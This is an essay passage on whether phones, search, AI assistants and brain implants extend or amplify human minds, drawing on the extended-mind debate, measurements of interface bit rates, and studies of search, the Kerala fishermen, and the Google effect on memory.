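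That fixes one premise of Wu's argument but weakens another. With a 2014 phone, the follow-up about Aquinas would separate clever users from dull ones, because the user had to read the search results and work out which mattered. With an assistant, the woman may only have to repeat what she hears. If the visitor would be just as impressed by a bored teenager wearing the same earpiece, the visitor has been measuring the assistant. The condolences would mislead him most, since he would take them as a sign that the woman was moved when she might barely be listening.

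A user who argues with the assistant, catches its mistakes and asks better questions than the teenager would is contributing to the answers, and experimenters can measure how much. Wu's visitor can't, because the curtain hides how much of the work the person did.

### Otto's notebook

The "man underneath" is a person who ends at the skin. Before Carr wrote, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that people don't always end there. Their paper *The extended mind* (1998) starts with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or with a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select it. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in position.

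Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would accept that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters. Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from this, known as the parity principle. When something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

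The extended mind is the bolder thesis that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, so that even beliefs can be outside the head. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who go to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and in which he writes down everything he learns. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto before he opened the notebook, because its entries do for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin would walk to the wrong place, so on their view the two men have different beliefs although their brains are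 identical.

Clark and Chalmers answered the obvious objections. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but surgery or a few drinks can interfere with Inga's memory. Otto reads the address with his eyes, but the Terminator in the film sees his memories displayed in his visual field, and we still call them memories. Otto's link to his notebook is slow, but they reply that Lucy, whose brain has only a poor connection to her biological memory, surely still has beliefs.

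The reply about Lucy makes it harder to use the extended mind in support of Vinge, whose route to superhumanity depended on ever closer interfaces. Clark and Chalmers consider a slow link good enough, so a notebook can be part of Otto's mind without bringing him any closer to what Vinge described.

### Phones, search engines and AI assistants as notebooks

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some useful objects become part of their users' minds. They identified three features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he finds. They mentioned a fourth feature, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but doubted that it was essential.

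Phones seem to meet the condition of constant availability easily. Most owners keep one within reach all day, and the search engine and the assistant come with it wherever there is a signal. But Otto also consults his notebook as a matter of course. Clark and Chalmers write that stored information counts less clearly as part of what a person believes if that person often says "I don't know" without looking. Someone who always uses the phone's contact list to ring friends is like Otto as far as phone numbers go, but hardly anyone searches the web every time a web page would be relevant. People consulted assistants even less routinely in late 2025, when 21 per cent of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, according to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite.

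A user can look up a contact on a phone in a tap or two. A search engine takes more effort, because the user has to choose the words, pick a page and find the right passage. An assistant is easier to use, since it accepts ordinary language and gives one answer. But it composes a new answer each time, so the answer may change when the user asks again, whereas Otto's notebook keeps the address he wrote in it.

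Another test is whether the person trusts the tool automatically. People rarely check a phone number stored in their phone before using it, but sensible people look at who wrote a web page before believing it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting, though certain files on a person's own computer might pass. Such users have since become fairly common, so the case against counting search engines is weaker than it was.

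Trust is the condition that AI assistants have the most trouble meeting. Margondai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models' stated confidence was 80 to 100 per cent whether or not their answers were right. Newer models have since replaced them, but Margondai and colleagues also describe automatic acceptance of the AI's output as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. A person who uses an assistant well therefore checks its output, and so does not meet the trust condition. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

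If that is right, the theory has a perverse consequence. The mind of a careless student who hands in whatever the assistant writes extends into the assistant, but a careful student's does not. A defender of Clark and Chalmers could reply that people rely on memory even though it is fallible too. Once an assistant is as reliable on some subject as a good memory, checking every answer would waste time, and automatic trust would be reasonable. This may already be true of spelling or converting miles to kilometres. An assistant could then be part of somebody's mind for spelling and an outside adviser on law, which is untidy but not absurd.

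Margondai and colleagues prefer a different category, "AI extenders", a term they take from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. A tool can be an AI extender without being trusted automatically, and the term draws attention to the fact that an assistant adapts to its user and has abilities of its own. The user may lose the skill that the assistant takes over, become dependent on it, or be manipulated by someone through it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and directs from within and what an extended process produces, as when a novelist begins a sentence and accepts the assistant's ending. Otto's notebook is a poor model for this because it contained only what Otto had written.

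### Part of the mind, or only in use by it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that because a thing is closely connected to a thinker, it must be part of the thinker. They think Clark and Chalmers make this mistake. The paper begins with a joke about it. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but they are not parts of the muscles. If a thing only had to be always at hand, heavily used and fully trusted to count as part of somebody's memory, a rock could qualify.

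Clark replied, in the chapter that follows Adams and Aizawa's, that a pencil's inability to think doesn't rule out its being part of something that does. No single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks that there is a spiral in front of it, yet such neurons are parts of the system that sees the spiral. We still need to explain how a thing that a thinking system has incorporated differs from a thing that it merely uses, and the conditions about Otto were an attempt to do that. Clark's argument about the pencil is the stronger one, but the muscle example still shows that close connection isn't enough by itself, and Clark agrees.

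In the same reply, Clark corrected a misreading that people who cite him on smartphones tend to repeat. He and Chalmers had claimed only that minds would extend into objects in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine and need no great leap in technology, not that this was common or had even happened. Their paper therefore doesn't establish that phone users have extended minds, which would take a separate argument about phones.

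Adams and Aizawa also argued that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, not because of what it is connected to. They proposed that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on it. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but it can't decide what a group of neurons means in the same way. They also argued that brains process information in distinctive ways. For instance, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, while a notebook preserves the middle just as well.

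Part of their evidence is now out of date. They pointed out that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, and that personal computers, phones and DVD players can't. Engineers have since built machines that do all of these things, although the machines may well do them differently from brains. This helps Clark and Chalmers less than one might expect, because a device that can hold a conversation looks rather like a second thinker, and people don't usually regard a helpful colleague as part of their own mind. Clark and Chalmers did allow, though, that a spouse, a secretary or even the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a person's beliefs.

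Clark has also worked on a case in which a machine takes Otto's place. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and called the result Digital Andy. When someone asks it a question, the software finds the stored passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model with the question. The three philosophers considered whether the model and the database formed a single extended system, as Otto and his notebook supposedly do, and decided that they did not. Their conclusion concerns the boundaries of the machine, so it doesn't settle whether using Digital Andy extends the mind of the person typing the question.

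Robert Rupert's objection is simpler. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he interpreted his opponents as claiming that parts of the environment are literally parts of human thinking. He defended a more modest alternative, embedded cognition, which holds that the mind relies very heavily on tools that remain outside it. On this view, Otto depends on his notebook so much that nobody could explain his day without mentioning it, but the notebook is not part of his mind.

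Clark and Chalmers had tried to answer this objection in advance. They argued that explaining Otto's walk by his belief that the notebook contains the address takes "one step too many", just as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. Rupert questioned a condition they were unsure about, that Otto must have accepted the information when he wrote it down. If they require it, then whether the notebook entry counts as a belief depends on an event inside Otto's head, which is roughly what the embedded view says. If they drop it, the mind includes far too much, a problem Rupert called cognitive bloat, because anyone carrying a trusted telephone directory would already believe every number in it.

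Rupert's dilemma seriously weakens Wu's argument. The contacts and notes on the woman's phone pass the test of past acceptance, but an address book could have done the same job in 1914. The abilities that amazed the visitor came from material she had never read. If past acceptance isn't required, then before she typed a word she already believed every verse of the Bible and knew the layout of every street on the map, and so did everyone else with a phone. A defender can instead compare searching to pressing the Tetris button, and say that it is part of her thinking even though the web's contents are not among her beliefs. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't give her the "extraordinary memory" that Wu described.

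### Clark's answer to the fear of decline

Chalmers and Clark have sometimes made stronger claims about phones than their 1998 argument required. In a foreword to one of Clark's books, Chalmers wrote of his iPhone, "Parts of it have become parts of me". The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025) quotes this line while attacking an article that Clark published in May 2025 about the Internet and generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures and the like). As she reports it, Clark considers the fear that wisdom will suffer and human creativity will become almost obsolete. He answers that people are "hybrid thinking systems" whose resources have never all been in the brain. If the brain on its own gets worse at something, this may be a "careful husbanding of our own on-board cognitive capital".

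Stock thinks this describes a loss as a saving. She asks what happens when the power fails. She also argues that quick wit, a good memory for poems and the ability to solve a crossword clue matter to us as qualities of particular people, so a machine that writes the poem or solves the clue doesn't replace them. And she asks how people who have lost their critical faculties are supposed to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

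The last objection should worry Clark even if he is right about where the mind ends. Husbanding a resource means saving it to use elsewhere. A driver who stops memorising routes has husbanded her attention if she uses it to plan her working day, but if she does nothing else any better, she has only become worse at finding her way. Clark's thesis allows for both outcomes, and finding out which is more common would require testing drivers with and without their phones.

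### Crows, calculators and the baseline

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that the merging of humans and machines "has already started, and we are a few years in". He suggested that people had stopped talking about the singularity partly because the word implies a single moment, whereas the merge would be gradual and therefore hard to notice. As evidence, he said that phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He thought a merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or might just mean that everyone becomes "really close friends with a chatbot".

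All of this evidence is about the power machines have over people. Altman wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the Internet and could wistfully remember having an attention span. If merging looks like this, it is close to the opposite of intelligence amplification, because even a complete merge could leave everybody thinking less well than before.

Alex Hudson replied that using technology, or deferring to it, is not a sign of merging with it. He can measure a gap more accurately with a laser than with a tape, but the laser is just another tool, and many adults trust calculators with sums they couldn't do by hand. If tool use counts, he wrote, then the merge has already started in crows. He would be more impressed by technical progress that happens without human involvement, such as software that discovers new materials or machines that design their own manufacturing methods. These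 would be good signs of progress in artificial intelligence, but they wouldn't show that anyone had merged with it, since a laboratory can run itself without changing the people outside it.

Hudson's point about crows is serious because older tools tend to meet whatever standard a phone meets. *The extended mind* lists precedents including multiplication with pen and paper, the slide rule and the rearranging of Scrabble tiles. Clark and Chalmers suggest that language may be the main way people extend their thinking, and that it may explain humanity's recent intellectual growth as much as any separate change in the brain does. If a phone makes its owner superhuman by becoming part of the owner's mind, then the first people who could write were superhuman too, and Vinge was forecasting something that had happened thousands of years earlier.

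Older tools have also improved people's abilities without making them anywhere near superhuman. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' skills in calculation and problem solving.

A defender of Wu can say that a phone gives access to vastly more than a notebook or a calculator does. That is true, and at some point this difference in degree might be enough. But then the argument depends on how much the person can do with the phone, and it no longer matters whether the phone is part of the person.

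The baseline problem also affects the third test, which compares the tool user with the best unaided person. Taken literally, "unaided" rules out pencil and paper. A decent mathematics student with a sheet of paper can finish long calculations that the best living mathematician could not do in her head, and nobody would call the student superhuman. The comparison is fairer if the unaided person can use whatever was ordinary when Vinge made his forecast, including paper, books and a calculator. Vinge himself evidently did not count his Ph.D. with a good workstation as superhuman in 1993, despite the top test scores.

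### What the answer changes for Vinge's forecast

Vinge's endpoint is about ability, because it requires superhumanly intelligent users. In the earlier example, a junior lawyer using a program finds 70 of the 100 errors in a contract, while the best lawyer in the country finds 90. Even if she always has the program with her, uses it easily and trusts it, and Clark and Chalmers are right to count it as part of her mind, she is still worse at checking contracts than the best lawyer. Rupert would say that the program is outside her mind, but he would agree that she finds 70 errors with its help.

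"The Extended Mind", by Clark and Chalmers, describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook brings him roughly up to the level of Inga, a museum visitor with an ordinary memory. Whether or not the notebook is part of him, it doesn't make him cleverer than everyone else. The paper is about where a mind ends, not how good it is.

The philosophy could change the verdict in one kind of case, that of the lawyer who merely copies out the program's complete list of errors. The credit seemed to belong to the program, but if the program is part of her mind, its success is arguably hers. The parity principle lends support to this view, since people would call her a prodigy if some unusual tissue in her brain had produced the list with no more effort or insight on her part.

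This is a good argument for a generous reading, and the lawyer's lack of effort doesn't refute it, because prodigies don't always make an effort either. But Vinge's forecast counts against it, because he listed superhumanly intelligent computers and superhumanly intelligent users of computers as separate possibilities. If copying the program's list made the lawyer superhuman, any superhuman machine would produce superhuman users as soon as somebody trusted it, and Vinge would have had no reason to separate the two.

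## How close has the connection between people and computers become?

The connection between a person and a computer is closer when it carries more bits per second in either direction, when requests take less time and attention, and when the device is there when the user wants it. Phones do very well on the last point. On bandwidth, Vinge gave figures of 100 bits per second for an early link into the brain and about a million for a connection to the optic nerve.

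### Thumbs and voices in bits per second

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compares how much information speech carries in 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, they carry between five and eight bits per syllable, where five bits are enough to pick one of 32 equally likely options. People speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, so all 17 convey information at nearly the same rate, about 39 bits per second.

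A person typing on a phone conveys roughly three bits of information per second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character when the reader has plenty of earlier text to guess from. Some letters are so predictable that they add almost no information, such as a "u" after a "q". Phone users type around 36 words a minute on average, which at five characters per word is three characters, or about three bits, per second.

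Someone talking at 150 words a minute is only about four times as fast as the phone typist. The bit rates differ by a factor of thirteen rather than four because the syllable method makes much less allowance for context than Shannon's estimate does, so it gives a higher figure for the same words. At one bit per character, the talker produces 12.5 bits per second. If 150 words a minute instead carry 39 bits per second, each word carries 15.6 bits and the typist sends about nine bits per second. Both methods put typing and speech far below Vinge's 100 bits per second.

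Information comes back from the computer faster. A person reading 240 words a minute takes in 20 bits per second on the first assumption and 62 on the second. The screen could show words much faster, and its signals already reach the brain through the optic nerve. Vinge's million bits per second is the rate at which the nerve can carry signals, and a reader understands only a tiny part of that.

### Speech and cursor implants in late 2026

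The fastest brain-computer interfaces use electrodes in the parts of the brain that control the hands or the muscles of speech. The user tries to move or talk, and software trained on earlier attempts works out the intended movement or words.

UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) gives the best evidence of a brain-computer interface working in daily life. ALS has weakened Casey Harrell's limbs and made his speech very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present. He averaged 56 words a minute, up from 31.6 in *A Lost Voice Regained*. Word accuracy was over 99 per cent in controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and Harrell rated 92 per cent of his sentences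 as accurate or mostly correct. He produced nearly two million words in those 3,800 hours, or about nine a minute, because he also spent time listening, thinking and operating his computer. An interface's top speed is therefore a poor guide to how much someone will want to send through it.

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, announced a faster result in October 2026. One participant in its speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words. The company had not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what kind of test produced the figure, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The result was also only 13 words a minute faster than the 62 that Stanford researchers had already reached with an earlier implant, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*.

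Typing by imagined finger movements is slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a man with a spinal cord injury used an academic system to type 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute from participants who matched ten letters to ten imagined fingers, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*.

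The same two assumptions about information put all these systems on one scale:

| Way of sending words | Words per minute | Bits per second at 1 bit per character | Bits per second at 15.6 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic typing implant | 22 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Thumbs on a phone | 36 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Harrell's speech implant, average | 56 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
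| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6.3 | 19.5 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 | 39 |

The best speech implant is twice as fast as typing on a phone and half as fast as talking. It is a great help to someone who can't speak, but it would slow down a healthy person who used it instead of talking.

Implants compare best with healthy hands in cursor control. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that, according to the company, able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. P15 is therefore probably faster than most mouse users, but this compares Neuralink's best participant with average people, and nobody outside the company ran the comparison. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło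 Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) also warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so their figures are hard to compare.

A cursor score can't go straight into the table either, because it measures choices among equally likely targets. On a screen keyboard with 32 keys, each click would convey five bits. If P15 kept up the record rate of 11.32 bits per second, that would mean 2.3 letters a second, or about 27 words a minute. Typing with the fastest thought-controlled cursor in Neuralink's trials would then be slower than typing with two thumbs.

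Vinge's 100 bits per second is still almost nine times the cursor record. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 for the company's implant, but the test came before any human trial and measured how much information the device could carry out of a brain, with no person deciding what to send. A link can still be very useful at far lower rates, and Harrell does his job with perhaps a tenth of Vinge's.

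The devices are also beginning to need less attention. Neuralink says its cursor users start by trying to move a hand, but stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software because the signals drift from day to day. Training the software on 50,000 hours of recordings cut this to about ten minutes for some of them. The speech system can now detect when users start and stop trying to talk, so they don't have to press a button. According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), users can also give instructions to Grok, an AI assistant from another of Musk's companies, without using their hands or voice.

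Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials, at least 21 of them Neuralink's, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). No regulator has approved Neuralink's implant for general use.

Several companies hope to avoid surgery by using ultrasound, which can detect brain activity because sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and blood flow rises where neurons are active. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced $252 million of funding in January 2026 (Waite, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's plan to put AI inside our minds*). It has not said publicly what applications it will offer. Before Merge existed, members of its team had used ultrasound to detect signals related to hearing in patients with brain injuries. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, was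 still recruiting for its first human study when it announced itself, according to Bridge Neurotech and Butterfly Network.

Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) makes a reasonable case for ultrasound. A thousand electrodes record from at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, while ultrasound could cover most of it. Aleph has produced a detailed image of a living person's blood vessels through the intact skull. But imaging blood vessels is a long way from reading a sentence, and blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons, so an interface that relies on it would have a delay that electrodes don't.

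### Would an implant help a healthy person?

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits of a brain implant from computers outside the body, with far less risk, expense and inconvenience. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and an implant is much harder to replace than a phone. The retina already sends nearly ten million bits per second to the brain, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Sending in more data would do little for a person's thinking unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. Bostrom suggested that improving all the parts of the brain involved would amount to building an artificial intelligence.

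Bostrom was mainly concerned with the information people take in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) also measures what they put out, estimating that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. The larger figure is based on the eye, where each of six million cones (the cells that detect colour) produces about 270 bits per second, as *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains. The smaller figure is a rough average over activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

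Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second includes only what changes the outcome of a task. Which key a typist presses counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. At one bit per character, a typist needs 120 words a minute to reach 10 bits per second, a speed only very good typists manage. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech doesn't really contradict theirs, because the syllable method gives high estimates and Zheng and Meister were looking only for an order of magnitude.

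If people decide what to do at roughly this rate, a link that carried 100 bits per second would be idle most of the time. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain connection than over the telephone.

Musk believes that the hands and mouth are a bottleneck for a fast brain, and that connecting the brain directly to a computer would release thoughts that are already there. On 30 October 2026 he promised that within a few years the output of Neuralink's device would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing". In 2024 he had expected to beat the world record by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The best cursor score in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second, so the record has roughly tripled in nine years, while one order of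 magnitude would be a tenfold rise.

Ray Kurzweil takes a similar view and now advises Subsense, a company that wants to put particles into the brain through the nose. He said that external devices slow people's access to AI and that the aim was to "merge the smartphone with the brain", according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of a headset at the same event.

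The dispute is about whether people form finished thoughts faster than their bodies can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, concedes that nobody knows for sure, because all the existing measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies and so can't rule out a faster process inside. Still, the evidence on memorising weakens Musk's view that the body is the bottleneck. People memorising digits barely move, yet their information rate is about as low as for typing, which suggests that the hands are not the limit.

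Jiang explains well why a busy brain might still have little to send. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn next, while the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest. Recording all of that activity in great detail might not reveal any more decisions. A speech implant could also pick up words that the user considered and rejected, or was only reading, so the user has to spend time confirming what they mean.

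Software can speed up communication by predicting the rest of a sentence, and Jiang counts this as a real gain. But if a program can guess the next ten words, a user who accepts them adds almost no information, so the words per minute rise while the number of bits the user contributes stays about the same.

None of this is an argument against implants for people who are paralysed. Paradromics responded to the finding of 10 bits per second by noting that coordinating the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second. The nerves and spinal cord normally do this without conscious thought, and a device that replaces them must do it too. Jiang adds that reliably recovering even a slow signal from a noisy brain may take a very large number of electrodes.

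Brain implants have not been shown to make healthy people more capable, and Neuralink's timetable is late for Vinge's forecast. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that the company hoped to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030, the last year of his forecast window. Testing whether the implant improved that person's abilities could begin only after the operation.

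### Voice assistants, smart glasses and the speed of memory

Vinge's later goal was access to information as fast as natural memory. An eight-word question asking for a friend's birthday takes 13 seconds to type at 36 words a minute and about three seconds to say. The Neuralink speech implant would need a little over six. OpenAI put the average response time of its GPT-4o voice model at 0.32 seconds when it launched in 2024, which is close to the usual gap between speakers in a conversation. Hearing a four-word answer takes another 1.6 seconds. The whole exchange takes about five seconds by voice, whereas someone who knows the date usually recalls it in about one.

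Even if the computer answered instantly, the exchange would take almost five seconds, because speaking and listening take up nearly all of the time. Harder questions take longer, since an assistant may have to search or reason before it replies.

Delays also slow people's own work, beyond the time they spend waiting. *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance* tested people who worked through a task step by step with a system's guidance. They worked 12 per cent more slowly than people who had no delay when the system took 1.65 seconds to respond, and 26 per cent more slowly when it took 3 seconds. The effect lasted for at least a few steps after the system sped up again. With no delay, people also got faster with practice, doing the last four steps of a block of twelve 36 per cent faster than the first four, and longer delays reduced that gain. A five-second exchange is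 therefore fine for settling an argument at dinner, but it would be a poor substitute for memory during skilled work.

Smart glasses can shorten the exchange without increasing bandwidth. A wearer who looks at a plant and asks "what's this?" needs only two words because the camera shows the assistant the plant. Jiang similarly argues that a few words are enough in conversation because people share a language, a history and a situation. An assistant that can see what the user sees, and knows what the user was doing a minute ago, needs fewer bits to understand a request. Saying two words takes under a second, so the exchange could take two or three seconds if the reply were as quick as the voice model's and short enough to read at a glance.

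To get closer to the speed of memory, the glasses would have to show information before the wearer asks for it. They might show an acquaintance's name beside her face as she approaches, and reading it could be as quick as remembering it. But people can attend to only about one thing at a time, so every label the wearer doesn't need distracts them from the person in front of them.

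## Did search engines and smartphones make people more capable?

A fast connection to a computer is worth having only if it leads to better answers or decisions. Some people thought search engines had provided these long before AI assistants existed. A blog post in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, called Google "our external brain". The writer reported using it hundreds of times a day, for tasks such as looking up the separate genome of mitochondria, comparing trains with flights between Venice and Rome, and checking a colleague's background.

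A patient person with a library card and a travel agent could have found out most of that in 1993. Search engines mainly saved time, and researchers can measure how much. They can also measure how constant access to answers affects people's memory, confidence and attention.

### Web search against a library

In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2014) timed people answering the same questions on the web and in a library. According to Chen and colleagues' 2010 draft, the questions came from 2,515 queries that people in the United States had typed into a major search engine on 6 May 2009. The researchers removed duplicates, searches for particular websites and requests for things like software activation codes, then turned the rest into questions and used 305 of them.

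The experiment had 244 participants, half of whom searched while the other half watched and kept a log. Each searcher got five questions and earned more for better answers. Some used the web in a computer laboratory. Others worked in a University of Michigan library without the web, though they could ask a reference librarian for help twice.

The web searchers answered 304 of the 305 questions, and the library searchers answered 275. On the questions both groups answered, the web searchers took an average of 7 minutes and the library searchers took 22.

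Questions taken from a search engine probably favour the web, since people tend to search for things they expect to find there. The published article therefore adds questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, a reference service. Searching the web was still faster for these, at 9 minutes against 19 in the library, but raters judged the library's sources better overall. On factual questions, Chen and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the web answers were correct, compared with 43 per cent of the library answers. About a third of the web searchers' factual answers were therefore wrong, even though they had a financial incentive to get them right.

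The library group had reference books, librarians and apparently the university's online catalogue, roughly what a well-equipped student had in 1993, so it is a good baseline for Vinge's forecast. Its results also quantify the objection that the advantage of Wu's woman behind the curtain was mainly speed. With a good library and about twenty minutes per question, ordinary participants could answer nine out of ten. In one respect, the experiment understates the time saved for most people, because the library group was already in the library when timing began.

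### Fishermen who could ring the market

Without a phone, someone on a boat usually can't find out what is happening on shore. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) studied sardine fishermen in Kerala, a state in southern India. They could visit only one beach market a day, because most markets closed at eight in the morning, and they couldn't find out prices at sea. Almost all of them sold their fish at their local market. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at two beaches within fifteen kilometres were about to leave without any fish. An average boat at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) of profit that morning.

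Mobile phone service reached three regions of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000, so Jensen could compare each region with those still without it. He surveyed 300 fishing units every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Before phones, nobody sold outside their home area. Afterwards 30 to 40 per cent of fishermen did so on any given day, often after calling several buyers from the boat to agree a price. In the first region to get service, the average gap between the highest and lowest prices fell from 7.60 rupees a kilogram to 1.86, but it fell only slightly in the other two. Before phones, 5 to 8 per cent of fishermen could not sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards practically all of them could. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent on average and consumers paid 4 per cent less.

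Critics have attacked the logic and statistics of Jensen's study, and some other researchers have reached contradictory conclusions. The Oxford Internet Institute asked how representative the findings were. Still, the changes in the data are hard to attribute to anything other than phones, because they arrived in the three places at different times. Any other cause would have had to reach the same places on the same schedule.

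The fishermen used ordinary mobile phones to call buyers on the beach for information, and the phones did no calculating or searching. The fishermen made better decisions because they knew more, and the largest gain was in how well fifteen markets worked together. Engelbart, who cared about the intelligence of groups, could have claimed this as a success more easily than Vinge.

### Tools that bring people closer together

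Psychologists call physical actions that reduce mental work, such as writing a shopping list, "cognitive offloading". *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) pooled experiments on it. Offloading improved performance more when experimenters required it than when people could choose, which suggests that people don't always use a tool when it would help.

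The same analysis found that offloading makes people's scores more alike. A likely reason is that a list helps a forgetful person more than somebody with an excellent memory, who would have remembered nearly everything anyway. This benefit differs from the one Vinge forecast, because a tool can bring most people close to the level of the best without taking anybody past it.

### The "Google effect" on memory

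In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on how access to computers affects memory. People who expected to be able to look something up later remembered the information less well, but remembered better where to find it. The psychologists concluded that the Internet had become a "transactive memory", a store of information outside a person's head that the person knows how to consult. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* compares this to a husband relying on his wife to remember a friend's birthday.

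In one of the four experiments, which didn't test recall, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, and then named the colours of printed words. People are slower to name a word's colour when its meaning is on their mind. After hard questions, participants were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", which suggests that not knowing an answer had made them think of searching.

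This experiment failed to replicate. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues reran 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one from the 2011 article. They tested 104 people and then 130 more. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that the result was not statistically significant in the first round (p = 0.26) or with both rounds combined (p = 0.45). Sparrow objected that the replicators showed each word several times and set a memory task only once per block, whereas the original set one before every word.

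Researchers in Berlin then reran the experiment with her corrections (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, 2020). They tested 117 people and analysed 89, leaving out the oldest to match the original study's undergraduates. After hard questions, participants took 821 milliseconds to name the colour of Internet words and 825 for other words. The researchers also found that the main 2011 analysis had used only four of the 24 words, and that it was unclear whether the original sample was 46 people or 69. I would now give the 2011 colour-naming result very little weight.

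The 2018 failure doesn't affect the recall experiments, but KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber* reports that other researchers repeated similar memory experiments without finding the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) offer an explanation in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*. They found the effect when a practice phase had shown participants that the computer saved things reliably, but no sign of it when the practice phase had shown that it didn't. People apparently stop memorising only when they trust the machine, and trust is also one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind.

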